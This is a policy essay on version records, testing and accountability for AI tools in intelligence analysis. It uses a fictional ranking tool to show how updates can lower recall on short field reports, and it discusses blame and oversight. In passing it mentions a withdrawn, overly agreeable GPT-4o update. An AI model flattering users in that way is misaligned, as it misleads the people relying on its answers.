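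Even a strict reading of the citation rules would leave a large gap, because they treat an AI tool as a source. An analyst who finds a report through a ranking tool cites the report and has no reason to mention the tool. Pangea Research also describes a rule that analysts must keep, for at least a year, a record of any rapidly changing source that shaped a product's conclusions. Saving a chatbot's answer would satisfy that rule without preserving the model that produced it.

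### New names for the same rules

These rules may now be hard to find under their original titles. On 29 September 2026 Trump directed the executive branch, by executive order, to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes his argument that the new term better captures the technology's promise. By November ODNI was listing an "SI Ethics" framework and interim guidance on "Foundation SI Models". The list still included the governance framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, so it is unclear whether ODNI considers that framework rescinded.

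Replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI) does not seem to have changed the rules themselves. Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* describes a Navy policy that keeps the statutory definition of AI under the new name. Marine Corps guidance does the same and leaves the rules on acquisition and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). An auditor in 2028 could still easily mistake the AI framework and the SI framework for two different documents, so a version record should cite a rule by its number and date.

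More changes may follow. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads a task force that has 120 days from early October to recommend the government's role in AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is due around the start of February 2027.

### Allied guidance

No allied intelligence service appears to have published a binding rule on versions of analysts' tools. The nearest equivalents are two voluntary documents from cybersecurity agencies. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from many other countries endorsed. The guidelines advise developers to treat major updates like new versions and to give users preview access so they can evaluate a change before it reaches them. In April 2024, the NSA and partner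 agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to run a full evaluation before redeploying an updated model.

Advice to analytic managers has concentrated on keeping up with advances in AI models. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, recommends that managers in both countries design for continuous improvements in models. An agency that follows this advice will have more versions to record.

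The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which must include how a version relates to earlier ones. But the Act does not cover AI that governments use only for national security.

### What vendors supply

Vendors of language models offer several ways to track changes, though none was designed for intelligence work. The most useful is a fixed version, a dated copy of a model that programmers can request by name. For example, OpenAI has sold "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" alongside "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. An agency that builds on the dated copy can keep using it while testing the next one.

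A fixed model name identifies the model but not the systems that run it. In August and September 2025, faults in those systems made some of Claude's answers worse, while the model names stayed the same. OpenAI has addressed part of this problem by returning a code, called a system fingerprint, that changes when its servers' configuration changes. A customer who stores the code with each answer can see that something changed but can't tell what it was.

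Vendors also announce when they will withdraw a version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and often gives more, as when it announced on 30 June 2025 that Claude Opus 3 would retire on 5 January 2026. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it withdrew GPT-4.5 in July 2025. Once a model is withdrawn, customers can no longer rerun old queries on it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later reruns possible in principle, but doesn't give customers a right to them.

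System cards are documents that accompany a new model and report its test results and known risks. They usually compare the model's average scores with those of earlier models. Averages hide new errors, and public benchmarks rarely resemble a set of short, translated field reports.

Change logs document some of the updates made between launches. After withdrawing its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its consumer chatbot, but an agency with its own deployment writes its own instructions and has to log them itself. On a classified network, the agency also installs the model, so only the agency can record the date its analysts began using it.

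### A version record for a ranking tool

A fictional tool called Tern shows what a useful record would contain. Tern ranks reports for analysts who cover a disputed border, and the analysts normally open the first 20.

To test Tern, the agency has built 800 cases, each with a question and 200 old reports. Experienced analysts have agreed which report in each case was the most important, and Tern gets the case right if it puts that report in the first 20. This measures something close to recall. The College of Policing's *Precision and recall* (2025), British guidance on testing AI tools, describes recall as the ability to find all the relevant items in a set of data. Precision is the ability to pick out only the relevant ones. Recall matters more here because an analyst can skip an irrelevant report but can't read a relevant one that never appears.

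| Entry | Tern 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Version 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the model file; replaces 4.1 |
| Dates | Received 2 March, tested 5–9 March, in use from 12 March to 28 May |
| What changed | The vendor retrained the model on newer press articles and intercepts; settings and document store unchanged |
| Test | Fixed set, third edition, 800 cases; results below |
| Known weakness | Ranks short field reports too low |
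| Approver | Head of analytic tools, 11 March, on condition that analysts receive a warning to search field reports separately |
| Products affected | 14 products that drew on field reports found with this version; software adds each one when an analyst publishes it |

The test results fill a second table.

| Material | Cases | 4.1 right | 4.2 right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
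| Press articles | 400 | 340 | 368 | 36 | 8 |
| Translated intercepts | 300 | 240 | 252 | 24 | 12 |
| Short field reports | 100 | 80 | 62 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 800 | 660 | 682 | 64 | 42 |

The update raised overall accuracy from 82.5 to about 85 per cent, and a vendor could honestly advertise it as an improvement, but accuracy on short field reports fell from 80 to 62 per cent. The compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, is 94 per cent overall but only 72.5 per cent for field reports.

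Counting the changed cases separately also helps show whether a difference is real. If the update had no effect on field reports, each changed case would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would happen about once in 1,900 tests. The improvement on intercepts is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would happen by chance about once in 15 tests.

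A fixed test set can mislead if its cases are too alike. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two date-stamped versions of GPT-4 by asking whether numbers were prime, and initially reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the test numbers were prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really distinguishing primes from other numbers. An agency would make the same mistake if it tested a launcher detector only on images that contained launchers, since an update that flagged every image would score 100 per cent.

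The test set can also miss rare failures. If an update ruins the ranking of one field report in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 test cases will include no example. The cases become dated too, so the agency needs to keep the old ones for comparing versions and add recent ones to detect drift.

### Tracing one assessment

On 6 April an analyst publishes a judgement that the neighbouring army is unlikely to cross the border before July. On 21 May a colleague finds a 40-word field report, dated 3 April, in which a railway clerk said the army was booking flat wagons for bridging equipment. The published judgement doesn't mention the report, and the analyst's manager wants to know why.

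The product's search history shows that on 5 April the analyst used Tern 4.2 to search for reports on the army's movements and opened the first 20 results. The clerk's report was 63rd. The manager checks the version record, which lists a known weakness with short field reports. The agency has kept version 4.1 and a copy of the document store from that day, so an administrator can repeat the search with the older version, which ranks the clerk's report 11th. A conversational tool's answers vary, so the same check would require running each version many times.

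The manager now has good evidence that the update kept the report out of the first 20, though the analyst might have opened and dismissed it even if it had ranked 11th. The record also shows that the approver knew about the weakness and had asked for a warning. The manager can check whether the analyst received the warning, but that alone doesn't settle who is responsible for the omission.

The record is more useful for checking other products. The manager can use it to find the 13 others that drew on field reports found with version 4.2 and have someone repeat their searches. Without it, the agency would treat the missed report as one analyst's oversight. Suppose a short report returns to the first 20 results for three of these products, and reading it changes the judgement in one. The agency can then correct two products, counting the border assessment. ODNI's list of policies includes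 a 2020 memorandum on revised or recalled products, so the intelligence agencies already have procedures for such corrections. The analyst can also explain the revised judgement accurately, as standard 7 of ICD 203 requires, by saying that the clerk's report was seven weeks old and the software had ranked it too low.

### Cost, secrecy and urgent fixes

Record-keeping takes time away from analysis. If each of Tern's test cases takes 15 minutes to build, the set takes 200 hours. After each update, somebody has to read the cases that changed. In this example there are 106, which would take about 18 hours at ten minutes each, or about 70 hours a year with four updates. An agency could justify that for a ranker that a hundred analysts use every day, but not for a tool that two people use to tidy up prose. For the smaller tool, the identifier and dates may be enough. Software can record them automatically,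 along with the search history, and analysts who had to type them in would soon stop.

Classification is a harder problem. A list of what an agency's ranker misses could help an adversary write reports that it would miss. ODNI also requires that, if a tool could reveal classified data it was exposed to, its output should normally carry the highest classification of that data. A record of failures on intercepts may therefore be too highly classified for some of the tool's users to see. ICD 505 allows separate registries for models that agencies must keep out of the common one, and an agency could split a single record in a similar way. Analysts would see the version, the dates and the warning about field reports, while a smaller group could also see the test cases. A policymaker might get only a reference number that an auditor could look up. If the warning itself is too sensitive to share,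 it is safer to keep using the old version for that material.

Vendors may refuse to explain how they retrained a model. In its 2020 framework, ODNI asked what limits might follow from a vendor's claim that its methods are proprietary. An agency can still keep a useful version record without the vendor's explanation. The agency found Tern's weakness by running two versions on the same cases, which required no knowledge of the training. It needed a reliable identifier, notice of the update and permission to keep the old version for a while, and a contract can secure all three. The 2025 law requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to offer agencies model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information, but agency heads only have to consider them. The vendor's explanation is still worth requesting because it can help testers decide where to look. Someone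 who knew that Tern's new training data contained no field reports would have tested field reports first.

The strongest objection concerns urgent security fixes. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the software around a model, waiting five days for a test could be worse than any ranking error. But the agency can't assume that the fix won't change the outputs. It would be sensible to install the fix, mark the version as untested, run the full test within days and return to a safe earlier configuration if the results are bad. Analysts would see the mark and check more of the output until the test is finished.

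### Changes approved in advance

US medical device regulation offers one way to avoid reviewing every update from scratch. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could instead approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

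A plan for Tern could allow the vendor to retrain it on newer reports of the same kinds, but not to add languages or replace the model. The plan could let a new version go live for a type of material if that version made errors on no more than 5 per cent of the cases that the old version got right. Version 4.2 would pass for press articles, at 2.4 per cent, and just pass for intercepts, at 5 per cent. It would fail for field reports, at 27.5 per cent, so Tern would keep using version 4.1 for those. A rule based on overall accuracy would have approved version 4.2 for every type of material.

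The plan could also approve urgent fixes as a class, with a short test the same day and a full test within a week. If officials accepted the plan as prior approval under the June 2026 memorandum, a vendor wouldn't have to wait for a signature while a system was under attack.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA is independent of the manufacturers it regulates, while an intelligence agency would probably write, approve and apply its own plan. Hospitals also learn whether a device works sooner than intelligence agencies learn whether an AI tool does. Companies that make general-purpose language models often can't predict what retraining will change, so they can't describe the change a year ahead. These plans therefore suit narrow tools such as rankers, translators and image detectors better than conversational tools.

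Small permitted losses can also add up. Suppose each update is allowed to get wrong up to 5 per cent of the cases that the previous version got right. If 12 monthly updates all reach that limit, and the errors are spread evenly, only 54 per cent of the first version's right answers will have stayed right all year, even though every update passed its test. The agency should therefore also compare each new version with the last one whose mistakes its analysts had a chance to learn.

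## Who answers for a judgement made with a tool

The manager who traced the railway clerk's report found out where the software had ranked it, but not who should answer for its absence from the assessment. The vendor had retrained the software, an official had approved it despite a known weakness, and an analyst had signed the judgement.

### Accountability, cause and liability

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a judgement, and to bear the consequences if it was badly made. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define it by asking "who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with which consequences. An analyst might answer to a manager for one paragraph, while the head of the agency answers to Congress for its whole record of warnings.

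Causal responsibility means only having contributed to a result. The retraining pushed the clerk's report down the list, so the vendor and the software both helped to cause the omission. But software can't be accountable, because it has nothing to lose and switching it off doesn't penalise it.

Legal liability is exposure to a punishment or a claim for damages. A bad assessment seldom leads to it, since American law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary judgements. The vendor might be liable if its contract promised a certain level of performance on field reports. Without such a promise, the analyst, the approving official and the vendor could all have to explain their part in a bad assessment even though none of them had broken the law.

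### Judging the process or the outcome

An agency can judge analysts on how carefully they reached a judgement (process) or on whether it proved right (outcome). Tetlock and Mellers concluded that the 2007 version of ICD 203, the American analytic standards, emphasised process. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which contains their chapter, summarises their view that analysts often answer more for following procedures than for being accurate.

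The case for judging analysts by their process is that they don't control events. Suppose 50 careful analysts are each right 80 per cent of the time and 50 careless ones 60 per cent of the time. If each answers one question, 10 careful and 20 careless analysts will be wrong. An agency that blames everyone who was wrong will blame 10 careful analysts and miss 30 careless ones. People who expect such treatment may also stay close to the consensus, because an agency can't fire everybody, or manipulate the score. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose, and who changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did. An analytic unit could similarly raise its score by adding easy questions to its forecasts.

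But people can also follow a process as a ritual. They may put their effort into convincing superiors that their work was rigorous, and reviewers who share an analyst's mistaken view will approve the work. A record of outcomes gives some protection to an analyst whose unpopular judgements keep proving right.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared judging forecasters on accuracy with judging them on process, in a tournament paid for by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these standards or to an equal mix of the two. Half of a person's process score came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations, and half came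 from counts of activity, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they included.

The table shows the Brier scores of each group's averaged forecasts, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The last column gives the probability someone would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Judged on | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
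|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Judging people on accuracy produced the best forecasts, though not by much, and judging them on process made their explanations more useful to others. A group with no accountability scored much worse, at 0.411, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to that group at random from the same pool. The accuracy group received new scores about three times a month. Analysts who wait years to find out whether they were right couldn't learn from their results in the same way.

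Blame after a conspicuous failure is a poor substitute for regular scoring. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call the usual pattern "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it warns more readily, and then they attack it for false alarms. The agency shifts its threshold for warning back and forth without getting better at telling threats from non-threats.

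The same can happen to software. Suppose a launcher detector finds 80 of 100 launchers and raises about 120 false alarms on 1,000 images without launchers. After a scandal over a missed launcher, the agency lowers the alarm threshold, and the detector finds 90 but raises about 240 false alarms. The agency could truthfully announce that an update had halved the number of missed launchers, even though, on a standard statistical model, the detector is exactly as good as before at telling launchers from lorries.

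Outcomes are a better test of a tool than of a single judgement, because a tool produces enough results to measure how often it is wrong. An agency could hold the office that runs the detector accountable for the detector's rates of misses and false alarms, and hold each analyst accountable mainly for how carefully they used it.

### Does accountability make people check?

Holding people accountable may also reduce automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tried this with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*.

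In a companion study, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for the others. On six further occasions, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, but they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six. They did so even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

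In the accountability experiment, participants did the same kind of task, but the researchers told different groups that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed of response or their tracking. A comparison group did not have to justify anything. Participants who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Having to justify speed or tracking did not have this benefit. An agency that tells analysts they are responsible for accuracy but counts how many reports they finish each week may therefore get little extra checking.

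Later tests were mixed:

- Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots and found no significant effect from making them accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to do all three.
- *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified friends and enemies with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable.
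- In an experiment with an AI dashboard, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more, whereas telling them about the system's errors did.

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed events the tool didn't announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. A manager's second signature may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

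When they explained their decisions, the pilots in Mosier's study also tended to "remember" signs of a problem that had not been there. Even an honest analyst could make the same mistake when describing why they accepted a tool's output, so an inquiry needs a record made when they accepted it.

Students in these experiments could check the aid against instruments that were always right, and accountability made some of them do so. Analysts often have no such instrument, and a stronger duty to check can't give them one.

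### Can the analyst who signs really answer?

That difficulty is the basis of an argument about who can fairly answer for a judgement:

1. A person can answer for a judgement only if they could have assessed its grounds.
2. An opaque tool that changes over time hides some of those grounds.
3. Therefore an analyst who signs a judgement that depends on such a tool can't fully answer for it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a "responsibility gap" opens when people operate learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict or control.

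The first premise seems fair as a rule about blame. Nobody should punish an analyst for ignoring a report that the software never displayed and that no reasonable search would have found. But the premise also seems to rule out much ordinary work, because analysts have always signed judgements that depend on people they can't check. They rarely meet the informant behind a report, whose mind is at least as opaque as a neural network, and they may not speak the language that a colleague has translated for them.

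Defenders of the argument can reply that informants and colleagues have track records and can be questioned later. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, describes the ability to build and test a source's reliability over time as a strength of human intelligence. If an informant has given 40 reports and other sources have confirmed 30, the analyst has some evidence of how reliable the next report will be.

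This is the right standard, but human sources don't always meet it. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to know about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American agencies received about a hundred reports of his claims, but the CIA could not question him directly until 2004, a year after the invasion. He had made the story up. Officials who relied on him faced the same difficulty as an analyst who relies on an opaque tool.

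Some tools meet the standard better than a person could. An agency that has kept an old version of a ranker can repeat a search exactly, but it cannot return an informant to an earlier state of mind. A tool falls short of the standard when someone changes it without notice. This is like replacing an informant with a stranger under the same code name. The record would still show that 30 of 40 reports were confirmed, but the original informant would have supplied all of them.

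The second premise is therefore true of some tools and false of others, depending on what the agency has recorded and kept.

The first premise is also too broad. A doctor who can't check a laboratory's chemistry can still answer for choosing an approved laboratory, ordering the right test and noticing a result that makes no sense. In the same way, an analyst can answer for the decision to rely on a tool, even if they can't assess every step behind its output. The rest of the responsibility should fall on whoever could have known about the problem or prevented it.

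| Who | What they could know or control | What they can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The results they opened, the other searches they ran and any warnings they received | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool for this judgement |
| Manager | The deadline and the reasoning in the draft | Whether the analyst had time to check, and whether the reasoning held up |
| Head of analytic tools | Test results and known weaknesses | Approving the version and getting warnings to its users |
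| Vendor | Changes to the model | Telling the agency honestly what it changed |
| Agency leadership | Which tools to buy, keep or withdraw | Filling the other roles and preserving the evidence |

Dividing accountability in this way may leave each person answering convincingly for a small part while nobody answers for the whole. To prevent this, the agency as a body should answer to its readers for the entire judgement and divide accountability only internally. A policymaker who acted on a bad assessment shouldn't have to find out which person in the agency to ask.

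### The moral crumple zone

Agencies may not divide the blame so carefully. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the person nearest to the system, even if that person had little control over it. The front of a car is built to crumple so that the driver survives. In Elish's metaphor, the person takes the damage, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

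One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light only showed that the system had sent the command to close the valve. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misread a misleading panel.

Dorton and Harper heard about a similar case, a false alarm on an aircraft carrier. Nobody had told the junior watchstander how the software labelled threats, but the officer still lost trust in the watchstander's section.

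Analysts are easy to blame in this way because their names are on the product. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that a person may be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine in practice. Workload can make this unavoidable. Suppose an analyst must approve 40 AI-drafted items in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. The analyst can check only 16 and must sign the other 24 unchecked. If one of those 24 is wrong, the agency can blame the analyst for signing it.

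Onlookers may make the problem worse. In a laboratory experiment, one person used an automated aid while another watched. The watchers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging how responsible the user was. The users had the opposite bias and tended to blame the system for bad results.

That second bias matters because people can also use a tool to avoid responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, by Cummings, argues that decision aids may weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. An analyst who says "the system ranked it low" may be giving a fair explanation or making an excuse.

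A 2018 accident in Arizona shows that both can be partly true. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to identify her correctly. Investigators criticised Uber's approach to safety, but also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible, but she was the only one who faced criminal punishment.

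### When the model has been withdrawn

Blame is especially likely to fall on the analyst if the tool no longer exists. In a hypothetical case, an analyst uses a summariser to condense 60 reports, then writes in February that a government is unlikely to resume missile tests. The agency removes the model behind the summariser in May, and the government tests a missile in October. An inquiry then finds that the assessment ignored one of the 60 reports, which described fuel deliveries to the launch site.

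The order to phase out Anthropic's tools showed how easily this could happen. An analyst whose work depended on one of those tools had no say in whether the agency kept a copy.

How much the inquiry can establish depends on what the agency saved. If the inquiry has the summary and the 60 reports, it can compare them without the model and see at once that the summary omits the fuel deliveries. It can also see whether the analyst opened any of the reports, and whether anyone had warned that the summariser tended to omit logistics.

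The inquiry can't find out whether the omission was a rare accident or a regular fault, or which other assessments it affected, without the original model. Running the summariser's replacement on the same reports won't answer these questions. If the new model mentions the fuel deliveries, that shows only that the two models differ.

If nobody saved the summary either, the analyst can't prove that the software left the report out. An inquiry might then conclude that the analyst saw the report and dismissed it, so the missing evidence would count against someone who had no power to preserve it. It would be fairer to hold whoever withdrew the model responsible for the gap. American courts sometimes apply a similar principle by letting a jury assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party's case. Agencies rarely withdraw a model to destroy evidence, though, so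 an inquiry shouldn't presume the agency guilty any more than the analyst.

The inquiry will also know that the missile test took place. Tetlock and Mellers cite research showing that people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was, and judge decisions more by their results than by the care taken in making them. The fuel report will look far more important in October than it did in February. One safeguard would be to mix the file with others on tests that never happened, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which assessment went wrong.

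Even a careful inquiry might find that the analyst had done enough if they had opened ten of the reports at random, run a separate search for activity at the launch site and stated in the assessment that it relied on an AI summary. Ten reports chosen at random from 60 would include any particular report only one time in six. The judgement would still be wrong, and the agency would still owe its readers an explanation.

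### The CIA report generated by AI

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of his disclosure differ on how much people were involved.

| Account | How it describes the report | What it says about people |
|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | AI "was recently used to generate" it | No claim that people were absent; they will remain involved when the agency's planned AI coworkers do basic tasks |
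| The Decoder, relaying Politico | The first "fully autonomous" report | People will continue to make the important decisions |
| Semafor | Written "without human involvement" | Later says only that it "may be the first" of its kind |

Under the first description, an analyst could have chosen the question, selected the sources, corrected the draft and approved it. The other two suggest that at least some of these steps involved no person. All three could describe the same event, since a model might write every word of a report that a person had requested and later approved. None of them identifies the report's subject or readers, or describes how anyone reviewed it.

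Somebody must have decided that the software should write a report, so "without human involvement" can hardly be true of the whole process. Accountability depends less on who wrote the report than on whether somebody examined its grounds before it went out. If an analyst compared its claims with the sources and approved it, that analyst can answer for it much as they would for a junior colleague's draft. If nobody did, the official who allowed reports to go out without review would have to answer for that decision and for any error that a review would have caught.

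The report may also have been an internal trial that no policymaker saw. In that case the agency would mainly have to explain what it learned. Readers of a real assessment would need to know which of these things happened, and they couldn't tell from the phrase "generated by AI".

### Proposals for analysts and their readers

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University proposed that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used. The researcher also proposed that agencies keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold reviews to find out when AI-derived judgements had led to mistakes. The logs and reviews would help with the withdrawn model, and separating the contributions would have made the CIA's report easier to understand.

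Labelling is difficult because, as the same proposal points out, generative AI can shape how an analyst frames a problem before there is any text to label. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for possible explanations of a troop movement, receives four and writes an assessment comparing them. The analyst may have written every sentence, but the list of explanations came from the chatbot. A saved conversation would reveal this influence even though a label on each paragraph would miss it. The Cipher Brief goes further and suggests that a searchable, auditable log of the analysis should replace the finished document as the main product.

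Martin describes intelligence as delegation, and on that account a service that hands part of its sense-making to a tool has delegated in turn. Under ordinary agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent generally remains responsible to the client for what the subagent does. By the same rule, the service couldn't blame the tool when a policymaker asks why an assessment failed. The comparison is imperfect because a tool, unlike a human subagent, can't be sued or dismissed, which leaves even more of the responsibility with the service.

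In their research for British intelligence bodies, Hughes and colleagues focused on what analysts should tell decision-makers. They concluded that the need to disclose AI depends on how much it influenced the judgement. If it only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could overload the reader or give the tool's output undue weight. But analysts should tell the reader about the AI if an error in its output would invalidate the judgement. Their interviewees generally thought that most final products needed only a statement that AI had been used.

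They recommend providing detail in layers. The assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and an annex should describe the tool's performance and limitations for those who ask. Officials could also have a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes decision. Their exercise with senior officials supported this advice, because participants with technical expertise led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

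They also suggest that analysts reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". A busy minister could use a single rating, but this suggestion is riskier for a changing tool because an update might make the history behind the rating obsolete without changing the rating. The agency should therefore reset the rating, or add a warning to it, whenever it installs a new version.

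Hughes and colleagues are ambiguous about who remains responsible. They write in their summary that the "intelligence function" produces the assessment, but in their conclusion that the analyst does. Holding the intelligence function responsible is easier to defend, because a single analyst often can't obtain error rates or test a model. It makes sense to hold the analyst responsible only if the agency gives them that information and time to use it.

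They add that an agency is still accountable if it avoids AI. British standards require analysis to be comprehensive, so if a tool could have found a pattern that people would miss, an agency that chose not to use it may have to explain that choice.

The American proposal supports labelling contributions, while the British research supports often leaving the label out. These positions conflict less if the agency logs every use of AI but tells readers only about the uses that affected a judgement. Someone would have to decide which uses those were, and analysts have an incentive to call a tool's role minor. An outside reviewer with access to the log could check whether they had been honest.

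### What inspectors and oversight bodies can check

In the United States, that reviewer might be one of the two congressional intelligence committees or an inspector general, who can demand an agency's records and interview its staff. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects whether agencies use intrusive powers lawfully, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines their policies, spending and operations. Most of these bodies have more experience checking legality and conduct than checking whether a model summarises reports well.

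With good records, an inspector who is not a machine-learning expert can still check whether somebody approved the version in use, whether anyone told the analysts about its known weaknesses, whether anyone opened the cited reports and whether any decisive use of AI was disclosed in the product. A random sample is enough to detect common failures. If 5 per cent of products had no human check, an inspector who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

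But logs can make analysts look more careful than they were. A log may show that an analyst opened a report for four seconds, but not that they read it. If analysts know that inspectors count opened reports, they will open more reports. Half of the process score in Chang's tournament came from counts of this kind, and the people judged on process alone forecast less accurately than those judged on accuracy or on both. Inspectors would learn more by asking an analyst to explain a judgement from the saved material and checking the explanation against the sources.

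An inspector can't tell from a log why a language model gave a particular answer, because the reasons in its output may not be the ones that produced the answer. The inspector also can't test a version of the model that nobody kept, or score a forecast about an event that hasn't happened yet.

Oversight often happens long after a judgement is made. Hughes and colleagues recount that the Butler Review of 2004 found that key British judgements on Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. Reviewers could compare the judgements with the underlying reports because both still existed. In February 2026, John Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 products after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had examined hundreds from the past decade (CIA, 2026, *DCIA Retracts Biased Intelligence Products to Reinforce CIA Analytic Objectivity*).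 A similar review in 2036 would cover assessments written with today's tools. If a vendor updates one of those tools monthly, it will have replaced about 120 versions by then.

The CIA calls the board's review independent and says that the 19 products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not free of political considerations. An internal review led by Ellis agreed. But the president appoints the board's members, so critics can ask whether the review was free of political considerations too. Tetlock and Mellers argue that political opponents need to agree on measures of performance before they know the results. For AI-assisted analysis, that would mean deciding which records to keep, and who may see them, before anyone knows whose judgement is wrong.
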